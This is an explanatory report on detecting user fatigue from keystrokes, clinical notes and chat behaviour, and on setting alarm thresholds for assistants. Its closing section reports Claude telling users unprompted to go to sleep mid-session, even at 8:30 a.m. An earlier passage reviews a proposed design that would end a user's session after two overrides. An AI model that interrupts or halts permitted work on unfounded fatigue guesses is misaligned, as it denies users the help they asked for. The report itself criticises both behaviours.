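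Acien, Morales and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population*, used data from the same 14 people but tested whether much shorter samples would be enough. Fourteen people are too few to train a large neural network, so they started with TypeNet, which had already been trained to recognize about 100,000 people by their typing. They left TypeNet unchanged and trained one extra layer on the fatigue data. The input was 150 key presses, with four timings for each but no record of which keys were pressed. The model compared two samples from one person and judged whether the person's state had changed between them. The researchers always tested it on someone whose data they had left out of training.

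This gave an AUC of 0.72. A simpler method that combines many decision trees reached 0.78 with five minutes of typing, or about 1,100 keystrokes. These results are respectable for so little typing, but the comparison was still between rested people and people woken at night. The model also separated the two states well for some participants and poorly for others.

The highest figure Acien and colleagues report, 0.80, came from artificial sequences in which a run of rested samples was followed by a run of fatigued ones. An algorithm added up the evidence from each sample until it crossed a threshold. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common, both rates were 20%, and the researchers subtracted this from 100% to get their figure. That isn't really an AUC. (If the rested and fatigued scores followed bell curves of equal width, error rates of 20% would correspond to an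 AUC of about 0.88.) The more serious problem is that the algorithm judged each sample against the same participant's other rested and fatigued samples. To use it, the developer would first have to supply typing from times when they were known to be exhausted.

The model also scored everyday typing from 251 healthy people for fatigue. The average score was lower in the morning and at midday than in the afternoon and at night. This pattern is plausible, but nobody had recorded how tired these people were, so the individual scores can't be checked.

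*Recognition of human daytime fatigue using keystroke data* (Ulinskas, Damaševičius and colleagues, 2018) reports the most striking accuracy figure. The researchers classified typing as showing low, medium or high fatigue and were right 98% of the time. Their four participants each typed a set passage every morning, afternoon and evening for two weeks. The researchers labeled the sessions by time of day, counting every evening session as high fatigue.

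Three of the four participants typed faster in the evening than in the morning, perhaps because they had already typed the same passage twice that day, so the model may have been detecting practice rather than fatigue. It also used a separate classifier for each pair of letters, which is practical when every session contains the same pairs but much less so when a user switches between code and chat. Ulinskas and colleagues did not test the model on new people, and they do not report keeping each typing session entirely in either the training data or the test data. If key presses from one evening were in both, the model could score well by recognizing that evening's typing.

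### A field test against people's own reports

Only a test in daily life, with people reporting their own fatigue, can show how much of this accuracy remains there. A recent test had discouraging results. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (Short, An and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,072 people who had gone to American emergency departments after car crashes, assaults and other traumas. An app recorded how they typed and scrolled on their phones, and they repeatedly answered questions about their symptoms, including mental fatigue.

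The researchers searched 943 measures for links with the symptoms and confirmed the links they found in a held-out half of the data. People who scrolled more slowly tended to report more mental fatigue, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.19. But for changes within the same person, the correlations were no higher than 0.07. Slow typing was more closely linked to pain than to mental fatigue, so a detector might register pain as mental fatigue.

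Short and colleagues then checked whether the measures could identify people whose mental fatigue was worse after six months than in the first week. Sensitivity was between 49% and 56% and specificity between 50% and 56%, both close to chance. They see some promise for screening, because about 75% of the people whom the measures did not flag had not gotten worse. But 72% of the whole group had not gotten worse, so knowing that the measures had not flagged someone added almost no information.

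The study's participants were recovering from injuries, and the changes took months rather than hours. A detector for long work sessions might do better, because its baseline would be only a few hours old. Still, the study shows that a statistically solid link can be useless for picking out individuals.

### Cameras, eye trackers and wearables

Other sensors measure the body more directly. *Integrating DRN-RF with computer vision*, a study of control-room operators, lists the usual signals: brain activity, heart activity, eye movements, blinking, nodding and the share of time that the eyes are closed. A camera also keeps working when the user reads for ten minutes without touching a key, and users spend much of a session with an assistant reading.

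Cameras and heart monitors are more intrusive than typing and mouse tracking, since a camera films the user's face and often the room, and a heart monitor collects health data. Their readings also vary with the task, not only with fatigue. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, people blinked more and for longer when the questions were harder, and less under time pressure.

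A watch that tracks sleep may be more useful to an assistant than any of these measures. Althoff's and Fang's teams both used such devices to measure how long people had slept or been awake, then looked for weak signs of this in their typing. A user willing to share sleep data could give it to the assistant directly. Acien and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adding typing measures to sleep-related ones did not improve the detection of mental fatigue, though the study relied on subjective questionnaires to label fatigue. Sleep data would not show how long the user had worked without a break, but the assistant can estimate that from its own record of the session.

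## Detecting fatigue from what users write and how they work with the assistant

Many chat assistants receive each message only when the user presses Enter, perhaps with a time stamp but without keystroke timings. They can therefore look for fatigue only in the user's wording, message timing and decisions. The largest study of fatigue in writing found a real difference between tired and rested doctors, but the difference was too small to show whether a particular doctor was tired.

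### What the assistant can observe

| Signal | How fatigue could cause it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long session | Time on task builds up | The user took breaks and left the session open |
| Late local hour | The body clock and long waking hours | The user works nights or got up late |
| Longer gaps between messages | Slower thinking, lapses of attention | The user is reading a long answer or waiting for a test to run |
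| More typos | Less careful typing and checking | Hurry, dictation or writing in a second language |
| Shorter requests | Less effort per message | Expertise, or earlier messages already gave the context |
| Repeated questions | The user did not take in the answer | The answer was wrong or confusing |
| Reversed decisions | The first decision was careless | New information, such as a failed test |
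| Faster approvals | Less checking | Trust in the tool, or simpler changes |
| "I'm tired" | The user feels tired | A figure of speech, as in "I'm tired of this bug" |

Late in a session, several explanations other than fatigue tend to arise together. By evening, the developer has explained the project, learned how the assistant works and moved from design questions to small fixes. All three would shorten messages and speed up approvals even in someone who was wide awake. Because the two changes share these causes, seeing both is weaker evidence of fatigue than it would be if their causes were separate.

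Session length is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how hard the work was. In *Association of Electronic Health Record Use With Physician Fatigue and Efficiency*, 25 doctors answered questions from the records of simulated intensive-care patients. On a physiological measure, 16% showed fatigue while looking up a patient's last recorded weight, and 60% while dealing with a lab value that might have been an error. A measure that changes this much between questions may partly reflect effort rather than fatigue, but the results suggest that two sessions of equal length can be very different in how demanding they are.

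The local time helps detect fatigue only if the assistant also knows when the user woke up. An assistant that guesses either time can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's Claude has been when it gave mistimed advice to sleep.

Repeated questions often reflect the assistant's answer more than the user's state. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analyzed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health with ChatGPT and Gemini. People repeated or rephrased requests more when they were learning or comparing options than when they were looking up a fact. Repetition also varied with the length and vocabulary of the assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that a conversation has run into difficulty, not as a direct measure of mental load.

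Users may also approve changes faster because they trust the assistant. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, describe a survey in which office workers put less effort into critical analysis when using AI, particularly if they had high confidence in it. A rested developer who trusts the assistant too much can also miss the deleted column, and a break wouldn't fix that.

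The clearest sign of fatigue is a user saying "I'm tired." But a user not mentioning tiredness is only weak evidence of alertness, because people who are short of sleep often stop noticing further decline.

### Doctors' notes after a run of shifts

The preprint *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023) looked for fatigue in emergency doctors' notes about their patients. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2025. The data covered 129,228 visits between 2010 and 2012, with notes by 60 doctors over 11,592 shifts. TechTarget's *Machine learning unlocks insights into physician fatigue* says the data came from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham.

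The researchers had no direct measure of fatigue, so they inferred it from recent shifts. They classed a doctor as tired if the doctor had worked on at least five of the last seven days, including the day of the note, and as rested if that day was the doctor's first shift in seven days. They trained a simple statistical model to tell the two groups' notes apart. The model used only summary measures of each note, such as length, reading difficulty, predictability and the share of words in various categories.

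This comparison would mislead if doctors saw different kinds of patients after a busy week. Hsu and colleagues found no significant differences in patients' age, sex or race. Of 154 reasons for coming to the hospital, 10 differed significantly, close to the about eight expected by chance. They also balanced the two groups of notes by the patient's complaint. A model given only the complaint did no better than guessing, while the full model reached an AUC of 0.60.

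A model trained on workload might have learned something about schedules that has nothing to do with fatigue. The researchers therefore checked its scores against conditions that they had not used in training:

- **Night shifts.** Scores were higher for patients who arrived between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., when only the overnight doctor took new patients. They also appeared to rise as the night went on, but that trend was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.
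- **Irregular hours.** Scores were higher when a doctor's shifts had started at widely varying times during the week.
- **Patient volume.** Scores were higher when the doctor had already seen more patients on that shift.

The first two results fit fatigue well. The third could also reflect hurry, because the analysis adjusted for the time of day. A doctor who has seen more patients than usual by 4 p.m. is probably having a busier shift and may be writing quickly to keep up.

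### Why the notes become predictable

Predictability had the strongest link with workload. To measure it, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, on the hospital's notes and calculated how well it predicted each next word. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = *p*^(−1/*N*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the whole note, and *N* is the number of words or word fragments in it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Tired doctors wrote notes with lower perplexity.

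Hsu and colleagues suggest that tired doctors may record less about the particular patient. A language model can easily predict a sentence reporting chest pain without shortness of breath, because it would fit hundreds of patients, but it could hardly predict that the pain began while the patient was carrying a piano upstairs. If tired doctors ask fewer questions, they learn fewer such details and use more stock phrases. The theory of rational inattention, which Andersson and colleagues tested on Swedish nurses, predicts the same kind of shift.

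Tired doctors also used "I" and words such as "think" and "believe" less often, and they used more words expressing certainty, such as "clear" and "never". Their notes were hardly any shorter, though. The correlation between length and workload was −0.014, which is a reason to be cautious about treating short messages as a sign of fatigue.

### Why an AUC of 0.60 can't identify one tired person

Even for predictability, the correlation with workload had a magnitude of only 0.092. Predictability alone would give an AUC of about 0.55. All the measures combined gave an AUC of 0.60, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

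The researchers tested the model on 11,772 notes, half from each group. If the notes were all independent, the margin of error on the gap between the group averages would be about 0.04 standard deviations. The true margin is wider because each doctor wrote many of the notes, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The sample size doesn't make it easier to tell whether a tired doctor wrote a particular note. The bell curves for tired and rested doctors' notes overlap by about 86%, so a threshold that flags 10% of rested doctors' notes would flag only about 18% of tired doctors' notes. The model classified 57% of notes correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

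The model could perform worse on people whose writing was not in its training data. The researchers kept each patient's notes together when they divided the data, but the same 60 doctors wrote both the training notes and the test notes. If doctors with a formulaic style also tended to work more days in a row, recognizing that style would raise the AUC. The checks against irregular hours and patient volume adjusted for differences between doctors, so style can't easily explain those results.

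Averaging scores over a whole shift would help, as it does with typing. The doctors wrote about 11 notes per shift. If the scoring errors were independent from note to note, the average score would have an AUC of about 0.80. The AUC would fall to 0.73 with a correlation of 0.1 between notes from the same shift, and to 0.66 with a correlation of 0.3. Comparing doctors with their own baselines should reduce the correlation, since much of it would come from personal style. On these assumptions, text might do better than the phone typing speeds described earlier.

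A developer's messages contain much less text, however. The doctors' notes averaged 328 words, or about 3,600 words per shift, while the developer's late messages are a word or two each.

### Fatigue scores and heart-attack tests

The study's most important claim is that doctors make worse decisions about whom to test for a heart attack when their predicted fatigue is higher. Testing is costly and can be invasive, so doctors should order it for the patients most likely to need it. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* gives the published result as a 19% lower yield (the share of tests that come back positive) for each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue. If 100 tests would normally find 20 heart attacks, a 19% lower yield means finding about 16.

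A full standard deviation is a large difference, since the average tired and rested notes were only about 0.36 standard deviations apart. A gap of 0.36 would go with a yield roughly 7% lower.

The estimate is also imprecise. The preprint put it at 18%, based on 1,017 tested patients, with a margin of error extending from about 1% to 35%. The number of days the doctor had worked showed no clear relationship with yield.

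Hsu and colleagues expected this. They argue that days worked is a crude label because a doctor on a first shift may have slept badly and one on a fifth may feel fine. If bad sleep and heavy workloads change notes in the same way, a model trained on workload will also pick up the effects of bad sleep. Some predictions counted as errors would then be closer to the doctor's true state than the label is. This answers the problem of imperfect labels well, and it is why the checks against night shifts matter so much.

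But the same reasoning lets in the patient. Suppose that a note's wording reflects the sum of three independent parts: recent workload *Y*, other causes of fatigue *D*, and the patient *X*, each measured from its average. The best linear prediction of workload from the wording is then

*Ŷ* = *k*(*Y* + *D* + *X*), where *k* = Var(*Y*) / (Var(*Y*) + Var(*D*) + Var(*X*))

The prediction includes *D*, as Hsu and colleagues want, but it also includes *X*. They leave *X* out of their proof because workload doesn't depend on the patient, but the model predicts from the wording alone, and the wording does depend on the patient.

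A patient with mild, ordinary symptoms may have a predictable note and a negative test, however alert the doctor is. The researchers adjusted for the patient's complaint, age, sex and race, but two people of the same age with chest pain can still be very different cases. Differences between patients may therefore partly explain why tests had a lower yield when notes were predictable.

In the preprint, scores varied with the patient's race. Notes about Hispanic patients scored higher than notes about white patients, by nearly four times the average difference between night and day shifts. For Black patients, the gap was more than twice the night-day difference. Doctors' workloads did not vary with patients' race. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors pay less attention to some patients in a way that resembles fatigue. If so, the differences in scores reflect a serious problem,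 but a break reminder would be the wrong response.

### When a language model wrote the text

The doctors wrote these notes long before AI drafting tools were common. Hsu and colleagues also had a language model write patient histories, and these scored 74% higher for fatigue than the doctors' own. Language models don't get tired, but they are trained largely to predict the next word, so their writing tends to be predictable, which is the detector's main sign of fatigue.

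The size of the effect with current assistants is uncertain. In the preprint, which gives the same figure of 74%, GPT-2 both wrote the histories and measured their predictability, so its histories were likely to look predictable. The method of choosing words also mattered. The histories scored 189% above average when GPT-2 always took the most likely word, but 8% above when it picked words at random according to their probabilities. The doctors' originals scored 66% below average. The 74% appears to be the difference between those last two figures, not a ratio.

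A detector like this would partly measure how much AI a person uses. If a developer types messages by hand all morning and pastes in a model-written summary after lunch, the fatigue score could rise even though the developer is no more tired. Autocorrect causes the opposite error by removing typos that a tired person would have left in. A personal baseline doesn't solve this unless the user relies on AI equally throughout the day. Software could exclude pasted text, but it would still have to deal with sentences that autocomplete finished.

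AI drafting also weakens the link between a "tired" style and poor work. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, reviewers rated discharge notes for 50 emergency cases. Model-written drafts averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.34 for completeness, while notes doctors wrote by hand averaged 4.20 and 4.03. The drafts were less concise, but a high fatigue score on such text would not be a reason to doubt its content.

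### Estimating a user's state from chat logs

A language model could also read the conversation and judge directly whether the user is tired. Hsu and colleagues showed 1,000 pairs of doctors' notes to a model called Vicuna-7B and asked which doctor in each pair seemed more fatigued. Its AUC was 0.535, barely better than guessing. Vicuna-7B was a small model from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. No one seems to have published a test of a current model on working conversations in which researchers measured the user's fatigue independently.

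Most related research concerns mental health. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) focuses on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress when it covers detecting problems from text, and it mentions tiredness as a symptom. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (2025), a model marked whether sentences from people's posts showed any of nine symptoms, including "feeling tired or having little energy". Tiredness is much easier to find in a post about someone's health than in a request to rename a variable.

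A model's judgment may also change when it reads the same text again. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) gave three models the audio and transcripts of 15 call-center conversations, split into 552 segments. Each model scored each segment four times on a large set of measures, such as emotion, engagement and style. Only 31 of 213 measures were highly repeatable in all three models, and only nine of those also had nearly the same values across models.

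Averaging the four runs raised the number of highly repeatable measures to 89. But an assistant deciding whether to interrupt someone would need to do those extra runs, and a repeatable score can still be wrong. For example, a model could consistently label every short message as tired. Krzemińska and colleagues tested only repeatability and agreement between models, not whether the scores matched what the callers felt. The models they used are also no longer the newest.

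The most detailed design is in *Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Wang, 2026), a proposal for limiting how much of a user's time an assistant takes up. It estimates mental load, which is related to fatigue but distinct from it, using message length, the time between messages and phrases such as "let me rephrase". Each new message counts for 30% of the running score and the previous score for 70%, so one odd message has a limited effect. Wang cites an earlier system, *GazeMind* (2026), as support for estimating a user's state from text alone, but GazeMind relies mainly on eye gaze.

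Wang has not yet calibrated the thresholds on users, and many people using an assistant normally would cross the one for dependence on the assistant. The design calculates the dependence score by dividing the number of questions and requests by the number of statements, then multiplying by the natural logarithm of the session's length in turns. The suggested threshold is 2, which someone who makes requests in half their messages would cross on the eighth turn.

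A separate rule estimates whether the session should stop, using signals such as slower replies, repetition and frustration. It starts from a 90% chance that the session is productive and acts when the chance that it should stop passes 70%. This requires evidence that is 21 times as likely in a session that should stop as in a productive one. If each of three messages is three times as likely in a session that should stop, the rule multiplies these ratios to get 27, which is enough for it to act. But the developer may have sent all three slowly because they were reading the same long error log. The rule would then count one cause three times, and if the developer overrode it twice, it would end the session.

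## Setting the alarm threshold

The best alarm threshold depends on how often users are impaired, how much a correct alarm helps, and how much harm a false one does, so a designer can't choose it from the detector's AUC alone.

### How many alarms are correct

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate:

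PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all checks that produce a correct alarm, and the bottom line is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm.

Suppose users are impaired at 10% of checks and the designer sets the threshold for 90% specificity. The weaker of two detectors has an AUC of 0.60, as the one based on doctors' notes did, and the stronger has an AUC of 0.80. A detector based on typing or text might reach 0.80 by averaging many samples, if the samples' errors were independent.

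If the scores of tired and alert users follow bell curves of equal spread, turning the earlier AUC formula around gives the gap *d*, and the gap gives the sensitivity:

*d* = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), and sensitivity = Φ(*d* − 1.28)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the average for alert users to flag only 10% of them. The weaker detector's sensitivity is 18%, as it was for the doctors' notes, so its PPV is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.090), or about 17%. The stronger detector has a *d* of 1.19, a sensitivity of 46% and a PPV of 34%.

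With 16 checks a day, one every half hour for eight hours, the two detectors compare as follows.

| | AUC 0.60 | AUC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Tired moments caught | 18% | 46% |
| Alarms that are correct | 17% | 34% |
| Correct alarms per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| False alarms per day | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In a five-day week, the developer would get about seven false alarms from either detector. The stronger one would also give about four correct alarms, and the weaker one between one and two.

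The 10% base rate is invented, and it affects the share of alarms that are correct as much as the choice of detector does. If 2% of users are impaired at ten in the morning, only 9% of the stronger detector's alarms at that hour are correct, whereas if 30% are impaired at midnight, 43% of the weaker detector's alarms are correct. A designer who knows how long users have been awake and working should therefore require stronger evidence of impairment early in the day than late at night.

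The same arithmetic applies to real data from a factory. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Concurrent Screening of Elevated Work-Related Fatigue*, Wang and Chen (2026) used overtime records, health checks and self-reported habits such as sleep to identify the most fatigued quarter of 314 employees at a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Their better model had an AUC of 0.77. At the threshold they chose, its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity 70%, so it flagged about 61 fatigued employees and 71 others, a PPV of 46%. The PPV is that high partly because defining fatigue as the top quarter fixes the base rate at 25%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 10%, it would be 22%.

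### When an alarm is worth its cost

Let *B* be the net gain from responding to a tired user, *C* the cost of disturbing an alert one, and *p* the probability that this user is tired. Responding gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays on average when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the assistant asks the developer to stop and reread a change. An alert developer loses 3 minutes, including the time to get back into the work, while a tired one saves an average of 12 minutes on later repairs. The request therefore saves time on average only if the chance that the developer is tired is above 3/15, or 20%. The developer is tired in 17% of the weaker detector's alarms, so using them would waste about a minute a day. For the stronger detector the figure is 34%, and using its alarms would save about four and a half minutes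 a day.

The designer could try to rescue the weaker detector by raising its threshold until even its least certain alarm had a 20% chance of being correct. It would then flag 0.7% of alert checks and 1.9% of tired ones. The developer would get an alarm about every seven or eight working days, and the detector would miss 53 of every 54 tired moments. The gain would be two or three seconds a day. (The stronger detector needs no such change. Its least certain alarms already have about a 20% chance of being correct.)

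The rule makes detection unnecessary when a safeguard takes very little time. Suppose the assistant puts the name of the column it is about to delete at the top of the approval request, which takes ten seconds to read. If the gain is still 12 minutes, the threshold is 1.4%. Even users the detectors don't flag have a 6% to 9% chance of being tired, so the assistant should show everyone the column's name.

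Very disruptive responses fail for the opposite reason. If ending the session would set an alert developer back two hours, the threshold is 91%, and the stronger detector would reach it in about one of every 1,400 moments when a developer is tired.

A detector therefore matters only when the response would take up a moderate amount of an alert user's time. With a gain of 12 minutes and the thresholds in the table, the weaker detector changes whether the assistant should respond only if the response takes up between about 1.2 and 2.4 minutes of an alert user's time. For the stronger detector, the range is about 0.8 to 6.2 minutes.

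Higher stakes also strengthen the case for checking everyone's work. Deleting a column from a live database can do far more damage than choosing a bad variable name. If rereading the change saved a tired developer two hours on average, a 2.4% chance that the developer was tired would be enough to justify the 3-minute check. The assistant should then require it at ten in the morning as well as at six in the evening, without having to guess who is tired.

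The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that isn't one. The corrections that Wang and Chen estimated imply that a score of 0.55 from their better model meant about a 75% chance of elevated fatigue, while the same score from their simpler model meant about 41%. If the threshold were 0.55, a designer who treated the raw scores as probabilities would respond too rarely with the better model and too often with the simpler one.

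### Where regulators set the bar for drivers

The European Commission's rules on drowsiness warnings require a car to warn a driver who reaches 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and allow it to warn at 7. The manufacturer tests the system, on a road or in a simulator, with at least ten people who had no part in developing it. They rate their sleepiness about every five minutes, and a warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher.

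The rules let manufacturers choose between the test of average sensitivity described earlier and a second test, in which the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity must exceed 20%. The Commission prefers the second test because it is meant to ensure that the system works for nearly all drivers. An average can hide a group of drivers for whom the system fails. A system that caught every drowsy spell in half the participants and none in the rest would pass the first test with an average sensitivity of 50%.

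Neither figure comes from weighing the consequences of errors. The regulation's preamble cites the "relative immaturity" of the technology and calls for requirements that manufacturers can realistically meet. The rules set no limit on false alarms, so a buzzer that went off every five minutes would score 100% for sensitivity. Only broader requirements would rule it out, such as the duties to analyze how the person is driving and to keep errors to a minimum.

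False alerts can make drivers lose confidence in a system and switch it off, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. The European rules allow carmakers to let drivers silence the warnings until the car is next started. Deans and colleagues suggest that a planned United Nations regulation could eventually limit false alerts, though they expected the first version to be no stricter than the European rules. The UN's vehicle forum has since voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on those rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

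Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, recommends in its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) that drowsiness detectors catch 40% of cases with no more than 0.5 false alerts per hour of driving. That limit is nearly three times the hourly rate of false alerts from the two detectors in the table. If a driver became dangerously drowsy once in ten hours, a system that just met these values would give about 0.4 correct alerts and five false ones, for a PPV of about 7%.

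Under the cost rule, such alerts are worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a drowsy driver is at least 12.5 times the harm of a false alert. That is easy to believe when a miss can end in a fatal crash and a false alert is just a chime. In the example of the developer who rereads a change, the benefit was only four times the harm. An assistant's designer who adopted the carmakers' tolerance for false alarms would be assuming that the stakes are as high as they are on a motorway.

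The guidance is far stricter for unresponsive drivers, with a recommended limit of one false alert per 1,000 hours. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) rewards cars that respond to this state by steering and braking to a safe stop on their own. At least part of the difference is because stopping an alert driver's car is much worse than sounding a chime. Unresponsive drivers are also very rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could far outnumber the correct ones.

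### What false alarms do to true ones

The cost rule treats each alarm as a separate event, but earlier alarms affect how people respond to later ones. Alarm fatigue, which is unrelated to tiredness, is the tendency to dismiss warnings, including correct ones, after many unhelpful ones. The best-documented examples come from hospital software that warns prescribers about drug interactions, allergies and doses.

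*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of order-entry software and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings. More recent figures are toward the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020.

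A high override rate isn't proof of alarm fatigue, because many of the warnings may be unnecessary. At the teaching hospital described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as very severe. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced almost half of all the warnings. When pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, so the prescribers seem to have been right to carry on most of the time.

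Comparing good and bad warnings in the same software gives better evidence. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings, and reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians also overrode 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Alarm fatigue could explain why clinicians dismissed the kidney warnings, which were usually worth heeding, about as often as the allergy warnings. Time pressure or doubts about the kidney advice could also explain it, and the study did not vary the number of false alarms to test which explanation was right.

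Removing poor warnings doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, another study in the review, the clinics had screened out unimportant interaction warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often. About a third of these overrides were inappropriate, and some put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

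If users ignore some alarms, the assistant needs to be more confident that an alarm is correct before sending it. Suppose the developer acts on only half of the alarms, but each one still interrupts their concentration for 3 minutes. The average gain from a correct alarm drops from 12 minutes to 6, and the required probability rises from 20% to 33%. The stronger detector's alarms, at 34%, would barely meet that requirement. If the developer learns to dismiss alarms in a second or two, *C* also falls and the required probability may not change much, but the alarms then achieve very little.

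A false alarm at eleven in the morning also makes the developer less likely to heed a correct one at six. The formula leaves out this effect on later alarms, so the designer should set the threshold somewhat higher than the formula gives. Without data on how users respond to repeated alarms from an assistant, the designer can only guess how much higher.

### Who gets the false alarms

A specificity of 90% is an average, and the detector will do much worse for some people. Suppose it uses one threshold for everyone, and one user's normal typing scores a standard deviation closer to "tired" than the average user's. The detector would flag that person in 39% of the checks made while they are alert. With 16 checks a day, this means 5.6 false alarms instead of 1.4.

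People with motor conditions are among the most likely to be in this position. Acien and colleagues note that researchers also use typing rhythm to detect and monitor Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, so a slow or irregular rhythm may reflect disease rather than fatigue. The database they used for everyday typing included people with these conditions and with rheumatoid arthritis, but they scored only the healthy participants. Their results therefore don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag people with any of these conditions.

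Someone writing in a second language may pause longer over words and correct more of them. Older users may type more slowly, and camera-based detectors can also work poorly for them. Deans and colleagues describe a vehicle fatigue camera whose specifications exclude people with white eyebrows or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

A detector that counts a late hour as a sign of fatigue can raise false alarms for night workers. A developer who slept until 4 p.m. and started work at 10 p.m. may be alert at midnight. Night work does make many people tired, so a higher rate of alarms isn't necessarily unfair to night workers, but the designer has to check whether the extra alarms are correct. Wang and Chen could not check this for their factory model because their data did not record who worked nights or rotating shifts.

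To earn points under Euro NCAP's protocol, carmakers must show that driver monitoring works for people aged 16 to 80, for both sexes, for all skin tones and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimeters. The system must also notify the driver if very dark sunglasses stop it from working. The European Commission's drowsiness rules have no explicit requirements of this kind. However, Euro NCAP's suggested dataset for measuring false alarms includes only one driver over 55. That is enough to reveal that a camera doesn't work at all on an older face, but too few to show that older people get twice as many false alarms.

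A personal baseline partly solves this problem. If the second-language writer always pauses longer, subtracting their usual pause brings their rate of false alarms back to about 10%. The baseline helps less if they write to the assistant in English and to colleagues in Spanish, because a baseline built on one language doesn't fit the other.

A personal baseline also doesn't help enough when a person's typing varies a lot from hour to hour, as it might with a condition whose symptoms come and go. Suppose a user's scores vary one and a half times as much as other people's. If the stronger detector only subtracts their average, it wrongly flags them in 20% of checks made while they are alert. Dividing by their own spread as well brings this back to 10%, but the same decline from fatigue now looks smaller next to their normal variation, so sensitivity falls from 46% to 31%.

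The user may already be tired when the assistant measures their baseline. Euro NCAP's protocol allows a car a learning period of up to ten minutes at the start of each journey before it has to detect drowsiness. An assistant that learned a new baseline at the start of every session would treat a developer who arrived exhausted as normal. A baseline built over two weeks has the same flaw if the developer slept six hours a night throughout, and people who sleep that little for that long often don't notice how impaired they are. The assistant could build the baseline using only days after a good night's sleep, but it would need the user's sleep data to identify them.

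## Break reminders and advice to rest

The simplest response to suspected fatigue is to suggest a rest. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude was doing this without being asked, and it sometimes told people to go to bed when it was morning.

### Claude's advice to sleep

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of people on Reddit have described Claude telling them to sleep or rest, in posts going back months. Some got a brief "get some rest". One user posted a reply in which Claude told them, for the third time that night, to go to sleep. Another wrote that at around 8:30 in the morning, Claude often suggested stopping and continuing "in the morning".

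Some users found the advice thoughtful, while others found it annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behavior a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

He did not give a cause, and the explanations from outside the company are guesses. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thinks Claude is repeating what people say in similar situations in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggests two other causes: the system prompt (hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation) and the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). He suggests that a nearly full window might prompt phrases like "good night". Users have also speculated that Anthropic wanted to protect their wellbeing or save computing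 power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both unlikely, because Claude isn't told how much a person has used it and Anthropic had just arranged for much more computing capacity.

If a full context window is the cause, the advice should appear late in long conversations at any hour. If Claude is echoing its training text, the advice should appear mostly when a conversation mentions the night, tiredness or a finished task. Replaying the same conversation at different lengths and with different clock times would help separate the two explanations, but no one seems to have published such a test.

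Whatever the cause, the 8:30 example shows that Claude was not reliably detecting fatigue. It may have had no indication that it was morning, since a person who returns to last night's conversation after breakfast is adding to a text full of signs of a late night.

Even at the right hour, "go to sleep" suits only a sleepy user, not a mentally fatigued one who needs a break.

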